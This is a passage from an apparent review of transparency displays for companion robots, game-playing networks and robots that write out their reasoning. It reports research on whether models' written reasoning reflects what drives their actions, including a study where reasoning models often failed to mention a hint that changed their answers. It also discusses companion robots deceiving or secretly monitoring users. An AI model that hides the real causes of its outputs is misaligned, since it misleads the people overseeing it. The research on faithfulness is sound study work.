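4. An open robot reveals that it has no such interests and exists only to keep its owner company. Once people understand how it works, it may also seem less intelligent.
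5. The owner therefore attributes less agency to it and gets less from its company.

The paper calls this "merely hypothesis", and the same researchers set out to show that a robot can be both open and emotionally engaging. The paper also gives a counterexample to the second premise. A television in the corner provides a kind of company, although everyone knows that it has no agency. Knowing this doesn't end the benefit, perhaps because viewers willingly suspend their disbelief or because some unconscious part of the mind is easily fooled.

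A display could test only the fourth premise, and the evidence so far is mostly against it. People who saw R5's plan on a phone rated the robot as more alive and friendlier. Pepper seemed to gain agency in the pilot study that displayed its goals, and people in the study by Zhao and colleagues felt more accompanied when they knew what Stretch was doing. In contrast, Rudaz and Licoppe report that people in the Pepper pilot study rated its communication skills higher when the tablet was blank.

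However, none of these displays showed why a robot seems fond of people, the fact that is supposed to weaken their attachment to it. R5's diagram listed what the robot was doing, and nobody had thought of R5 as a friend. A proper test would need a robot that people are fond of and a display that plainly shows why it seems fond of them.

### A cat with a battery icon

Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026), in *What Does a Meow Mean?*, tested the signals of a robot cat meant for older adults who live alone. The cat meows and purrs, and its collar has coloured lights and a small screen for icons. In an online study, the researchers asked 315 people over 65 to imagine living with the cat, showed them nine situations and asked what it might be trying to communicate. Everyone saw the lights, and one group also had icons, another had sounds and the third had both.

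| Message and icon | Icon and sound | Icon only | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for medicine (pills) | 62% | 85% | 41% |
| Needs charging (battery and plug) | 79% | 70% | 49% |
| Invitation to play (ball of yarn) | 71% | 80% | 52% |
| Response to petting (relieved cat face) | 83% | 79% | 88% |
| Median of all nine situations | 62% | 70% | 41% |

The icons helped people a great deal, except with petting, where a purr was enough. A battery and plug on a cat's collar make it very clear that the cat is a machine. Yet in an earlier pilot study, 105 people saw a set of signals that included three about the battery, and they still rated their liking of the cat at 7.0 out of 10. People can apparently like an animal-like robot that displays signals about its battery. But they only saw the cat in online animations, and the pilot didn't compare it with a cat without the battery signals, so the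 signals may still have made people like it less.

The petting icon shows a relieved cat, whereas a display of the robot's actual processing might read "Touch sensor active, playing purr". The collar therefore adds to the illusion. Chi and colleagues count an answer as correct if the person understood the message the designers intended. That message is true for the battery icon, but the petting icon is meant to show that the cat enjoys being petted, so people who read it correctly learn something false. The labels on MiRo's chart of "emotion" carry a similar risk.

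### Whether the illusion is the deception

Theodorou and colleagues accept that openness may make a companion robot less useful and want developers to be aware of the trade-off. But they also remark that such a robot exploits its users' feelings without regard for the EPSRC principles, which suggests an argument for openness despite the trade-off. If a companion comforts its owner only because she believes that it cares about her, the comfort depends on deceiving her. She would lose something if the robot were open, but that loss would not justify a designer in continuing to deceive her. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) similarly holds that the worst thing about such robots is that people may start to believe the robot understands and shares their deepest feelings. In Wortham and Theodorou's third premise, a very similar belief is what makes a companion valuable.

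Defenders of companion robots can reply that owners are not deceived. *The Social Triad model of Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) discusses the comparison with puppets, where the audience knows what is going on and plays along. This reply works for many owners, but it also removes the case against openness about how the robot works. Owners who are only playing along have no false belief for a display to correct, and they can continue to play along when they see a battery icon.

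An experiment on teasing supports the idea that people can enjoy a trick they see through. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), people enjoyed a robot more when it made deceptive movements while handing something over than when it handed the object over directly. They also rated the teasing robot as more deceptive, less reliable and less safe. If a companion has to be trusted to be useful, as Wortham and Theodorou assume, a deception that people notice could reduce the usefulness it was meant to protect. However, the teasing lasted only a few seconds, so the results may not apply to a robot that pretends affection for months.

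Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, points to evidence that people treat robots as more than tools however transparent their machine nature is. If so, both sides of the dispute face a difficulty, because a display is unlikely either to spoil a robot's companionship or to stop people from becoming attached to it. An owner could still grieve when a robot breaks, even if its design fully met the EPSRC principle. Attachment is not the same as a false belief, though, and a display may correct what people believe about a robot without changing how they treat it.

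Some of the people most likely to use these robots may not be able to treat a robot as alive while knowing it is a machine. The Conversation's *How to design trustworthy robot butlers* says that companion robots have improved the quality of life of elderly people with dementia, and that some vulnerable people believe the robots are animals or people. For them, openness could conflict with usefulness, because the benefit may depend on the mistaken belief. There is almost no evidence on how displays affect this group. In the ward study, researchers questioned staff but not patients, Zhao and colleagues recruited healthy adults, and the people who judged the robot cat could all complete an online survey.

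Other prospective users do seem to want openness. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), people who discussed robots for mental wellbeing asked for clearer information about what such a robot can do and how its makers developed it. One suggestion was to let users ask the robot common questions directly. Wortham and Theodorou also mention companion robots that secretly monitor a patient's health. A live display would make such a robot less useful to the clinic by revealing the monitoring, but it is hard to see the end of secret observation as a loss for the patient.

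Wortham and Theodorou hoped to run trials in a place such as a retirement home to test whether openness made people feel more or less bonded to a robot. For a companion like the cat, half the residents could have a collar that gives the real reason for each purr. Over several months, the researchers could record how often people pick the cat up and whether they think it misses them. For residents who can't follow the collar or soon forget what it said, the 2020 framework for assistive robots suggests that a caregiver should watch over the relationship and correct anything harmful. The display might then be more useful to the caregiver, who could see that a timer had made the cat call for attention and tell a worried resident that it was not in pain.

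## Game-playing networks: heat maps and reward bars

The robot cat's designers can look up why it purred because they wrote the rule. Nobody writes such rules for a neural network that learns a game by trial and error. Its programmers decide what earns points and how the network adjusts itself. The network then plays thousands of games, changing its internal numbers slightly after each move so that it comes to choose higher-scoring actions.

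One small network described below combines 11,200 input numbers into 64 others, which takes about 717,000 learned weights. None of the weights has a name, and each decision depends on many of them at once. Unlike R5's plan, this network has no labelled steps that a display could light up. Designers need another method to work out what to show, and that method can be wrong even when the network plays well.

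### A tank with four targets

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two kinds of display on students without training in AI. They built a strategy game in which a learned program controls a tank in the middle of a map divided into four quadrants. Each turn, the tank must attack an object in one of the quadrants, such as a fort, a city or an enemy tank. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. When it dies, its score is final.

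The first display used reward decomposition, which splits the expected score of each action into named parts. The researchers sorted points into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly ones, and trained a separate network to predict each type. If Q꜀(s, a) is the prediction for type c when the tank takes action a in situation s, the total is

Q(s, a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s, a)

The tank took the action with the highest total. The screen showed each prediction as a bar, with 24 bars for the four actions.

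The second display was a saliency map, a heat map showing which parts of an image most affect a network's output. A program altered one object at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or changing the object's health by 30 per cent, and gave the altered scene to the network. The more the prediction changed, the brighter the object appeared. Separate maps covered health, size, tanks, cities or forts, and friends or enemies.

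The researchers told students that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This comparison is easy to grasp but misleading, because the network receives the whole scene at once.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose the tank's two best options are a large enemy fort and a small one. The numbers here are invented.

| Points the networks expect from | Attacking the large fort | Attacking the small fort |
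|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | 70 | 45 |
| Destroying enemy forts | 90 | 120 |
| Damaging friendly forts | −15 | −30 |
| Destroying friendly forts | −10 | −35 |
| Damaging towns or cities | −5 | −10 |
| Destroying towns or cities | −5 | −15 |
| Total | 125 | 75 |

The tank attacks the large fort. The totals show only that it preferred this target by 50 points. The bars show that the tank expected slightly more reward from enemies at the small fort (165 against 160), but also much heavier losses from harming friends (90 against 35).

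Those losses look odd, since neither action harms a friend, but the real networks predicted similar ones. During training, the tank sometimes made random moves, including attacks on friends, and the networks learned to predict the resulting penalties. The random moves stopped after training, but the networks still predicted the penalties. They therefore predict more penalties for a tank that survives longer, so a fight in which the tank loses a lot of health can get a better score.

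To draw the map for one bar, the program raises and lowers each object's health and keeps the larger change in the prediction. For example, the bar for destroying enemy forts predicts 90 points. If changing the tank's own health moves the prediction to 60, and changing the large fort's health moves it to 114, the tank scores 30 and the fort 24. The program then divides each score by the highest value it has recorded for this kind of map, say 60, and draws the tank at 0.5 and the fort at 0.4. The map shows that the tank's health matters slightly more to this prediction, but not whether better health would raise or lower it, because the program discards the sign of the change.

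### What the students understood

Each of the 124 students saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. None was studying computer science or had taken an AI course, but 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. On each of 14 turns, they predicted the tank's target, then saw its move and their display. They had eight minutes for most turns, and studying a paused game is much easier than following a moving robot.

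At the end, the students described how the tank made its decisions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account, reports that the researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: that the tank acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

| Comparison | Score for understanding |
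|---|---|
| Both displays against neither | About 23 points higher (p = 0.005) |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | Higher (p = 0.012) |
| Everyone with maps against everyone without | Possibly higher (p = 0.086) |

The 23-point difference is calculated from the printed analysis of variance because the scores appear only in plots. It is about 0.74 standard deviations, slightly less than the gain from R5's display.

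Anderson and colleagues conclude that students needed both displays to do significantly better than students who had neither. But they report no test of whether both displays worked better than the bars alone. The group with both displays also saw up to four rows of maps per turn, while the group with only maps saw one row.

Some of the gain may come from students repeating what the screen showed, as with R5. Of the 46 students who wrote that the tank maximises its score, 36 had seen bars showing expected scores. Better evidence that the bars helped comes from the eight students who noticed that the tank was oversensitive to penalties, which no label mentioned. All eight had seen the bars, though more than 50 others who saw them did not report it.

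The displays did not clearly improve predictions. Accuracy varied greatly from turn to turn and did not rise during the session, and each of the four groups did best on some turns. But the bars seemed to help when an enemy tank was on the map. Most students expected the program to attack it to protect a friend, but the program ignored enemy tanks unless there were no other enemies. None of the six bars was for tanks, which may have been a clue.

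Predictions did improve in the bottle-opening study, but those viewers saw a familiar bottle, while each turn of the tank game presented a new trade-off. Understanding the general policy was apparently not enough to predict which option the network would choose.

### Too much to read

On three turns, students with both displays made the worst predictions and those with neither made the best. On one of these turns, the tank attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A student with neither display predicted this correctly by assuming the tank would choose its target by lowest health. A student with both displays tried to combine health, friendship and the tank's own condition, and predicted the wrong target.

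One student who saw both displays called the information "confusing all around". The group with both displays ran out of time on 17 turns, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Students who saw the bars also rated the task as more mentally demanding than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007).

A designer could reduce the load by comparing only two actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that subtracts one action's bars from another's, and a more compact version that keeps only the decisive differences. In the invented example, the large fort's only disadvantage is 30 fewer points for destroying enemy forts. Two of its advantages, 25 points for damaging enemy forts and 25 for not destroying friendly ones, together outweigh this, so a viewer could read three numbers instead of 24 bars.

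Other work adds information instead. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits expected rewards by when they should arrive. This could show a penalty predicted for the tank several turns ahead, but it would put even more on the screen.

### Only the bars choose the move

The bars are faithful in one important respect, because the tank adds them up to choose its action. If the penalty bars were smaller, it might attack the small fort. The predicted penalties were wrong, but the display was right to show them because they influenced the choice. The designers could offer such bars only because they had trained the networks to keep the parts separate. Bars added to a player after training would not determine its moves.

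The bars don't show why each network made its prediction. Heat maps are meant to show this, but they don't affect how the tank plays, so its play can't reveal whether a map is wrong. Someone therefore has to check that the map reflects what the network has learned.

### Heat maps of a network with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised such a check for networks that classify images:

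1. Compute a saliency map for a picture, such as a bird, with the trained network.
2. Replace the learned weights in the network's last layers with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue towards the first layer until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original, by eye and with measures of similarity.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explains what a trained network has learned should change when its weights are randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, but maps from the plain gradient did. The outlines in the virtual-reality robot study came from the same kind of sensitivity calculation as the plain gradient.

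For two other methods, a numerical comparison that distinguished positive from negative influence found almost no resemblance to the original maps after the researchers randomised the top layers. But a person could still see the bird's outline in the new maps and might have taken them for sensible explanations.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The network could only memorise the wrong labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

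Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed methods to an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no trained network, but its pictures look very much like some saliency maps. Viewers already know that the bird is the important part of the photo, so an outline of it looks like a good explanation for the network's decision.

These results do not transfer directly to the tank game, whose maps came from altering whole objects. Even for image classifiers, the check may be too weak to show which method is better. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports new tests with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the correct label. In these tests, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the check too.

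### Changing the game to test the story

Viewers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a saliency map that does depend on the network. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. If the map highlights the area around the tunnel, viewers may wrongly conclude that the network has learned to aim at tunnels.

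Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 46 claims that researchers had drawn from heat maps in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of the network's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game. Two came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man.

| Story suggested by the map | Change to the game | Result |
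|---|---|---|
| The Breakout network aims at tunnels | Moved the wall and its tunnel sideways, or mirrored the scene | The tunnel did not stay equally bright: it faded when moved left and brightened when moved right |
| The Amidar network uses the displayed score to find its way | Froze the score, counted it down, reset it or made it random | Play worsened to differing degrees, but the map's brightness at the score followed almost the same pattern |
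| The Amidar network watches for enemies that come close | Measured distances over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies | Brightness had almost nothing to do with distance |

The tunnel test casts more doubt on the interpretation of the map than on the map itself. The pixels around the tunnel may well have affected the network's output in the original scene, but the network did not respond in the same way to a tunnel elsewhere. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the displayed score mattered, but it could not show how, because it looked much the same whether a change to the score harmed play a little or a lot.

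The researchers tested only one trained network per game, so other networks might have learned something closer to the stories. Still, their advice to treat saliency maps as a source of guesses is sound. A developer can test a guess by moving the wall, but a lay observer with the same map on a live display can only watch, and may think the false story is confirmed whenever the ball goes through the tunnel.

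Heat maps can help when observers only need to know where a network gets its information. Anderson and colleagues describe a study in which Greydanus and others added hint pixels to the frames of a game. The maps could help non-experts notice that a network was relying on the hints. The researchers knew the right answer because they had added the hints themselves.

### Guessing what Ms. Pac-Man is trying to do

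Newer work on saliency has not removed these doubts. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that researchers have used saliency maps of game-playing networks mainly as exploratory tools, and proposes systematically measuring how the maps change during training. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) presents a new saliency method but leaves tests with people to future work.

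Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on people in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained networks to play Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life quickly. One hundred people recruited online each answered four questions for each kind of explanation. In each question, they saw a scene with an explanation and chose the network's goal. Guessing would get 25 per cent right.

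| Explanation | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| Video of what the network did in a similar scene during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Text describing its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map for its next action | 22.5% |

With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of a scene people think matter for a goal differ from those the networks use, so people consistently reason their way to the wrong answer.

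People did better than chance with the reward chart mainly because they recognised the network whose goal was to lose a life, which was the only one with negative expected rewards. Unlike the tank's bars, the chart did not name the type of reward, so people had little to help them tell rewards for dots from rewards for ghosts.

People learned most about the network's goal by watching more of its behaviour, without seeing any of its internal processing. This suggests that any display of processing should have to outperform a plain recording. However, a single saliency map concerns only the next move, so a test about goals puts it at a disadvantage.

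People's ratings of how well they understood each explanation, and how easily they could identify the goal, did not correlate with their accuracy. People were also often overconfident. For the text about the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose.

### Looking for named concepts inside a network

A more ambitious approach is to find words for what happens inside the network. Its activations are the numbers it calculates for a particular input. To look for "the king is under threat" in a chess network, researchers can collect positions with and without such a threat and search for a pattern that separates them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes this for a network with 270 million parameters. If r is the row of activations for a position, the researchers look for a row of weights v such that

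v · r (concept present) > v · r (concept absent)

A display could then show "king under threat" whenever v · r was high. Researchers use similar probes on robots driven by language models. But a successful search shows only that the network contains the information, and the network might not use it when choosing a move.

Researchers can test whether a concept matters by changing it and seeing what the network does. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) reports on agents in a combat game that have built-in concept slots. In one episode, a slot was usually active while a particular enemy was near, and its activity dropped sharply when that enemy died. Forcing this slot off cut the win rate from 100 to 10 per cent, and forcing it on cut it to 20 per cent. The agents depended on the slot, but each result comes from only ten games, and forcing a slot to an extreme value could disrupt play whatever the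 slot represents. Forcing off other slots gave win rates between 0 and 90 per cent.

*Prism* (2026) goes further by having a board-game-playing network assign a concept to each position before choosing its move. This makes the concept part of the decision, like the tank's reward bars. When the researchers substituted a different concept, the move changed in 69.4 per cent of 2,500 trials. In the rest, the move stayed the same, perhaps because the position left little choice. A screen that always named the concept as the reason for the move would overstate its importance in such positions.

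Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. They hope that each nonzero number stands for one recognisable concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on language models and found that, in many settings, common quality scores were similar for trained models and for models with random weights. The problem resembles the one with guided backpropagation seven years earlier, but it may not be equally severe in game-playing networks.

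A small game with known rules makes such methods easier to check. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the Game of Hidden Rules, in which a network moves objects into buckets and its only feedback is whether the game accepts each move. The researchers know the hidden rule, so they can look for features inside the network that match it, but they still have to infer how the network represents the rule.

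### Reading a program and interpreting a network

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) starts from the problem that researchers have no record of a large network's true reasons to check an explanation against. Testing explanation methods on simple rules instead would prove little, because simple rules leave the methods little to get wrong.

In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a microprocessor that engineers fully understand. They found patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised.

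Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console that used this kind of chip so that gradient-based explanation methods can run on it. Their versions exactly reproduce the original software's memory and screen on all 64 games they tested. Researchers can therefore use a method to identify which part of the machine produced a pixel, then check the result. Maier and colleagues demonstrate this for the path from joystick to screen. Such checks could expose bad methods, but only the console's mechanism is known, so they would not reveal why a network playing on it had moved the joystick.

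The alternative is to learn a readable strategy from the start. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) presents methods that learn strategies as executable programs, for chess and for tasks on a grid. If such a program itself chose the moves, a display could light up each step as it ran, as R5's did, without a second method to infer the reasons. But a program that only imitated a network could match most of its moves while choosing them in a different way.

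To be readable, a program also has to be short. Many viewers misunderstood R5 even though it had only six drives. A learned chess program could be perfectly faithful and still be useful only to programmers.

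## Robots that write out their reasoning

Some robots now write sentences as they work, such as "Turn the knob on the stove", that lay observers can read. These robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually start with a network that can already answer questions about pictures, then train it on recordings of robots. The text the model writes before or while it acts is called a reasoning trace. Unlike a saliency map, a reasoning trace is in plain language, so a display can show it unchanged. But a robot can write a sensible sentence and then do something unrelated.

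### How a robot comes to write sentences

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) explains that vision-language-action models represent movements as tokens too. OpenVLA, an open-source model, produces seven tokens for each movement of a robot arm. They cover the change in position, the rotation and the gripper, and each token stands for one of 256 possible values.

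Because words and movements are both tokens, a model can learn to write words first. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to do this. Before it moves, their version writes six things in a fixed order:

- the task in its own words
- a plan
- the current sub-task, with a short reason
- the next move, such as "move left"
- the position of the gripper in the camera image
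- the names and positions of the objects in view.

They mainly wanted to make the robot more capable. In 314 trials per model with a real arm, the version that wrote text succeeded 66 per cent of the time with a familiar camera view and 64 per cent with an unfamiliar one. OpenVLA trained on the same recordings without text succeeded 44 and 30 per cent of the time. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) says that the field still lacks a principled understanding of which kinds of reasoning improve a robot's actions. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, announced in September 2025, also writes out its thinking in ordinary language before it moves.

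One reason for caution is that software wrote the training texts afterwards, from recordings of people steering the robot arm. Nobody asked those people why they moved it as they did. One program found the objects, another turned the arm's path into phrases such as "move up", and a language model wrote a plan and short reasons to fit. The robot therefore learned to write the kind of plausible explanation that a language model gives for a person's movements.

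### Turning on a stove

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, print the text that a model called DeepThinkVLA wrote at the start of a simulated kitchen task. The instruction was "turn on the stove". The model then works in a cycle:

1. It receives the current camera images and the instruction.
2. It writes about 50 words. They state that the stove is at the middle right of the picture, that its knob needs turning and that the arm is near it. The last sentence is "Turn the knob on the stove."
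3. From the images, the instruction and this text, it calculates the next ten movements in a single pass. Each consists of seven numbers, three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.
4. The robot makes the ten movements. The model then receives new images and writes a new text.

The model writes the text before the arm moves, so a screen could show it in time for an observer to compare it with what the robot does. But an attempt at this task can last 300 movements and produce up to 30 texts. If they were all as long as the first, the observer would have to read 1,500 words to follow the robot turning one knob. A display for lay observers would probably have to show only the last sentence of each text, leaving out what the model wrote about the scene.

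Writing also slows the robot down. Zawalski and colleagues' model has to produce about 350 tokens per step instead of seven. To save time, they reused parts of its text, such as the plan, for five steps. This made the model 24 per cent faster, and it succeeded at least as often in a small test. But a display could then show a plan that is several steps out of date.

Suppose the gripper slips off the knob, but the next text reads "The gripper is holding the knob. Turn the knob." Seeing this mistake would be useful to a visitor, who could notice that the gripper was empty and conclude that the robot was about to try to turn a knob it wasn't holding. That conclusion would be right only if the model acts on what it writes.

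### A plan that people can see and edit

In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested written robot plans with 35 people they describe as non-expert users. Participants typed a request, such as clearing two cups and a bowl into a box, and the language model GPT 5.1 turned it into a list of steps for two robot arms. Participants could watch the plan in a simulation, revise it and then run it on the real arms.

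Everyone used three versions of the system, in varying order. One hid the plan, and another showed only its main steps. The full version also showed the small movements within each step and let people play the steps one at a time and edit them.

| Rating | Plan hidden | Full version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, from 1 to 7 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 0.026 |
| Sense of control, from 1 to 5 | 3.15 | 3.50 | 0.007 |

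The gain in rated transparency is about a third of a standard deviation. It would not remain significant after a strict correction for comparing three versions, but the gain in control would. The version with only the main steps did not differ significantly from either of the other two on these ratings.

Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need both to see the plan and to interact with it. The results don't establish this, because a study of 35 people could easily miss a modest benefit from seeing only the main steps. The full version added detail, playback and editing together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. People found the full version more demanding than the one with only the main steps (p = 0.002) and completed the tasks about equally well with all three versions.

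The transparency score comes from six items in a questionnaire by Angelopoulos and colleagues, including one on whether the robot's behaviour is predictable. These items measure how well people feel they understand the robot, and with the diet app, even explanations without content raised that feeling. The researchers did not ask anyone to predict where the robot would put a cup. Some comments do suggest that people learned something. One participant said that the listed steps showed how the system had misunderstood a request.

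The list accurately shows what the robot will do, because the robot carries out those steps, but it doesn't show why GPT 5.1 chose them. Six people complained that similar requests produced different plans, and one was still confused about why a request had worked the first time and then failed twice. The researchers explain that language models vary their output and that a different order of steps sometimes left an arm unable to reach its target, but the screen showed neither of these facts.

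SHRIMP also shows its plan before the robot moves, and the plan comes from a separate language model. A vision-language-action model writes new text every few movements while the robot is working. Lay observers might find these updates much harder to follow, and SHRIMP did not test them.

### Changing the words

Let x stand for the images and the instruction, t for the text and a for the movements. The model works in two steps:

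t = write(x), a = act(x, t)

The second step receives the images and the instruction again along with the text, so the network may calculate the movement from the images and instruction alone. In that case the text has no effect on the movement, even though the model wrote it before the robot moved. To test for this, researchers change or delete the text, keep the images and instruction the same, and see whether the movement changes.

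Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tasks, with 600 attempts in each condition. A program replaced the names of objects in the instruction, in the robot's written reasoning or in both, for example changing "stove" to "cream cheese box".

| Instruction | Robot's text | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
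| Wrong objects | Correct text inserted | 59.3% |

The last two rows provide the best evidence that the text matters. The robot had the same wrong instruction in both, and only the inserted text named the right object. Success rose on all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 percentage points, which would not have happened if the text were just a caption with no effect on the robot's actions. The researchers predicted before the test that the correct text would bring success to within 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points. The robot evidently used both the instruction and its own text.

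The effect also depended on the task. These ten tasks used the same table but had different goals, so the robot could identify its goal only from words. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene did more to determine the goal, wrong names in the text lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested the same model and found that its written reasoning had much less influence. They ran the same 100 simulated attempts with different reasoning texts, keeping the instruction correct. The robot succeeded 86 per cent of the time with its own text, 89 per cent with a corrected one, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with none. None of these differences was statistically significant. Changing or deleting the text did alter 19 to 27 per cent of the gripper commands, but the direction of the changes did not match the words.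 Gibberish had about as much effect as a false statement about what the robot was holding.

The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. Trinh and colleagues found that wrong object names lowered performance by about 8 points, averaged over all four sets of tasks. Karnik and colleagues can rule out a loss of more than about 5 points, so some difference would remain even if their attempts were spread evenly over the four sets. The edits also differed. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name in every text, often with things that were not on the table, while Karnik and colleagues left a text alone if it contained nothing to change.

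Karnik and colleagues also compared what the robot wrote with how its gripper moved. When the text mentioned grasping or releasing something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0 per cent of cases and the opposite way in 14.9 per cent. In the other 76.1 per cent, it moved no more than 2 millimetres during the robot's next ten movements.

The large share without movement is not strong evidence that the texts were wrong. The researchers searched for keywords and counted 81 per cent of all texts as an intention to grasp or release, but "Pick up the cream cheese" can be a true statement of intent while the arm is still on its way. The contradictions are harder to explain. After texts about releasing something, the gripper closed 23.7 per cent of the time and opened 8.7 per cent of the time. Some of those texts may have referred to a later step, but an observer would still read "release" on the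 screen and see the gripper close.

### Models that act on what they write

Other models rely on their text more. Trinh and colleagues describe a test of GraspVLA in which the text and the instruction named different tasks. The robot completed the task named in the text in 94 per cent of trials and never completed the one in the instruction. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that replacing the text in navigation tasks changed the decisions that followed. Plausible but wrong reasoning had a similar effect, which suggests that the model was not just copying words such as "left" and "right".

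Karnik and colleagues also tested Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene the car was about to turn left at a yellow arrow, but the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers inserted text that mentioned the arrow and instructed the car to stop, the planned path had the car slowing towards the stop line.

They then trained a second program to judge the text as the model wrote it and steer the wording when the text seemed to be going wrong. On 300 difficult simulated drives, this cut the share with a collision from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. They did not change the driving network, so the improvement must have come through the text. Over all 888 drives, the fall in collisions was small and not statistically significant.

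Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a reason not to trust such text completely. On 200 road scenes, they compared a model from the Alpamayo family with a version that had received further training to drive better. The version with further training often planned a more accurate path even where its text was no better, or was worse. This is compatible with the result for Alpamayo 1.5, because a network can use its text while camera input also affects the steering without passing through the text.

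Foutter and colleagues also explain why a match between a robot's words and its movements doesn't show that the words guided the movements. A faithful text has to agree with the scene and the action, but a model can write such a text and still calculate the action without it. If a car writes "Stopping for the red light" and stops, the text may have led to the stop, or the red light may have led to both. Only an experiment that changes the text can separate these cases, and an observer watching a live display cannot run one.

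### Hints that go unmentioned

The tests so far show whether the text affects the action, but not whether the text leaves out something else that affected the action. To check for omissions, researchers plant a hint and see whether the model mentions using it.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether text models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. When the hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In most cases, someone who read the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

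Those figures may not apply to robots. The models in that study wrote long arguments about exam questions, while a robot writes a few short statements about a scene. The robot's omissions could be worse, though. The model trained by Zawalski and colleagues always fills in the same six items, none of which would record that it chose a cup because of a sticker on it.

Engineers could run a simple version of the test on a robot by putting a red sticker on whichever cup it was supposed to pick up during training, then moving the sticker to another cup. If the robot followed the sticker but wrote only "The cup is next to the plate", the display would have left out the real cause.

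### Reading the network instead of its text

The original OpenVLA writes no text. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), Lu, Li and colleagues built a live display for it by reading its activations with probes. Probes are small, separately trained programs that look for a particular fact in the activations, much like the search for "king under threat" in the chess network.

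OpenVLA's language network has 33 sets of activations, one after another, each with 4,096 numbers. If h is one of these sets, a probe calculates

y = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a row of 4,096 learned weights, b is another learned number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means the fact is probably true, for example that the robot has grasped the bowl. To train the probes, the researchers recorded 50 successful attempts at moving a bowl to a plate in simulation. A program with access to the simulation labelled which facts were true at each moment.

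Lu and colleagues' display shows the camera picture next to a list of facts. A fact turns green when it becomes true and red when it stops being true. Afterwards, the user can move a slider back through the task. The display is intended for operators and experts, and entries such as "on-table(bowl_1)" would need rewording for anyone else. Lu and colleagues did not test it on users.

The probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time in most of the 33 sets. Lu and colleagues caution that the task was easy, because most objects stayed in the same places and the robot always put a bowl on the same plate. The accuracy figure can also make a probe look better than it is. The researchers excluded facts that were almost always true or almost always false, but kept any that were true at least 1 per cent of the time. For a fact that is true 5 per cent of the time, a probe that always answered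 "no" would be right 95 per cent of the time.

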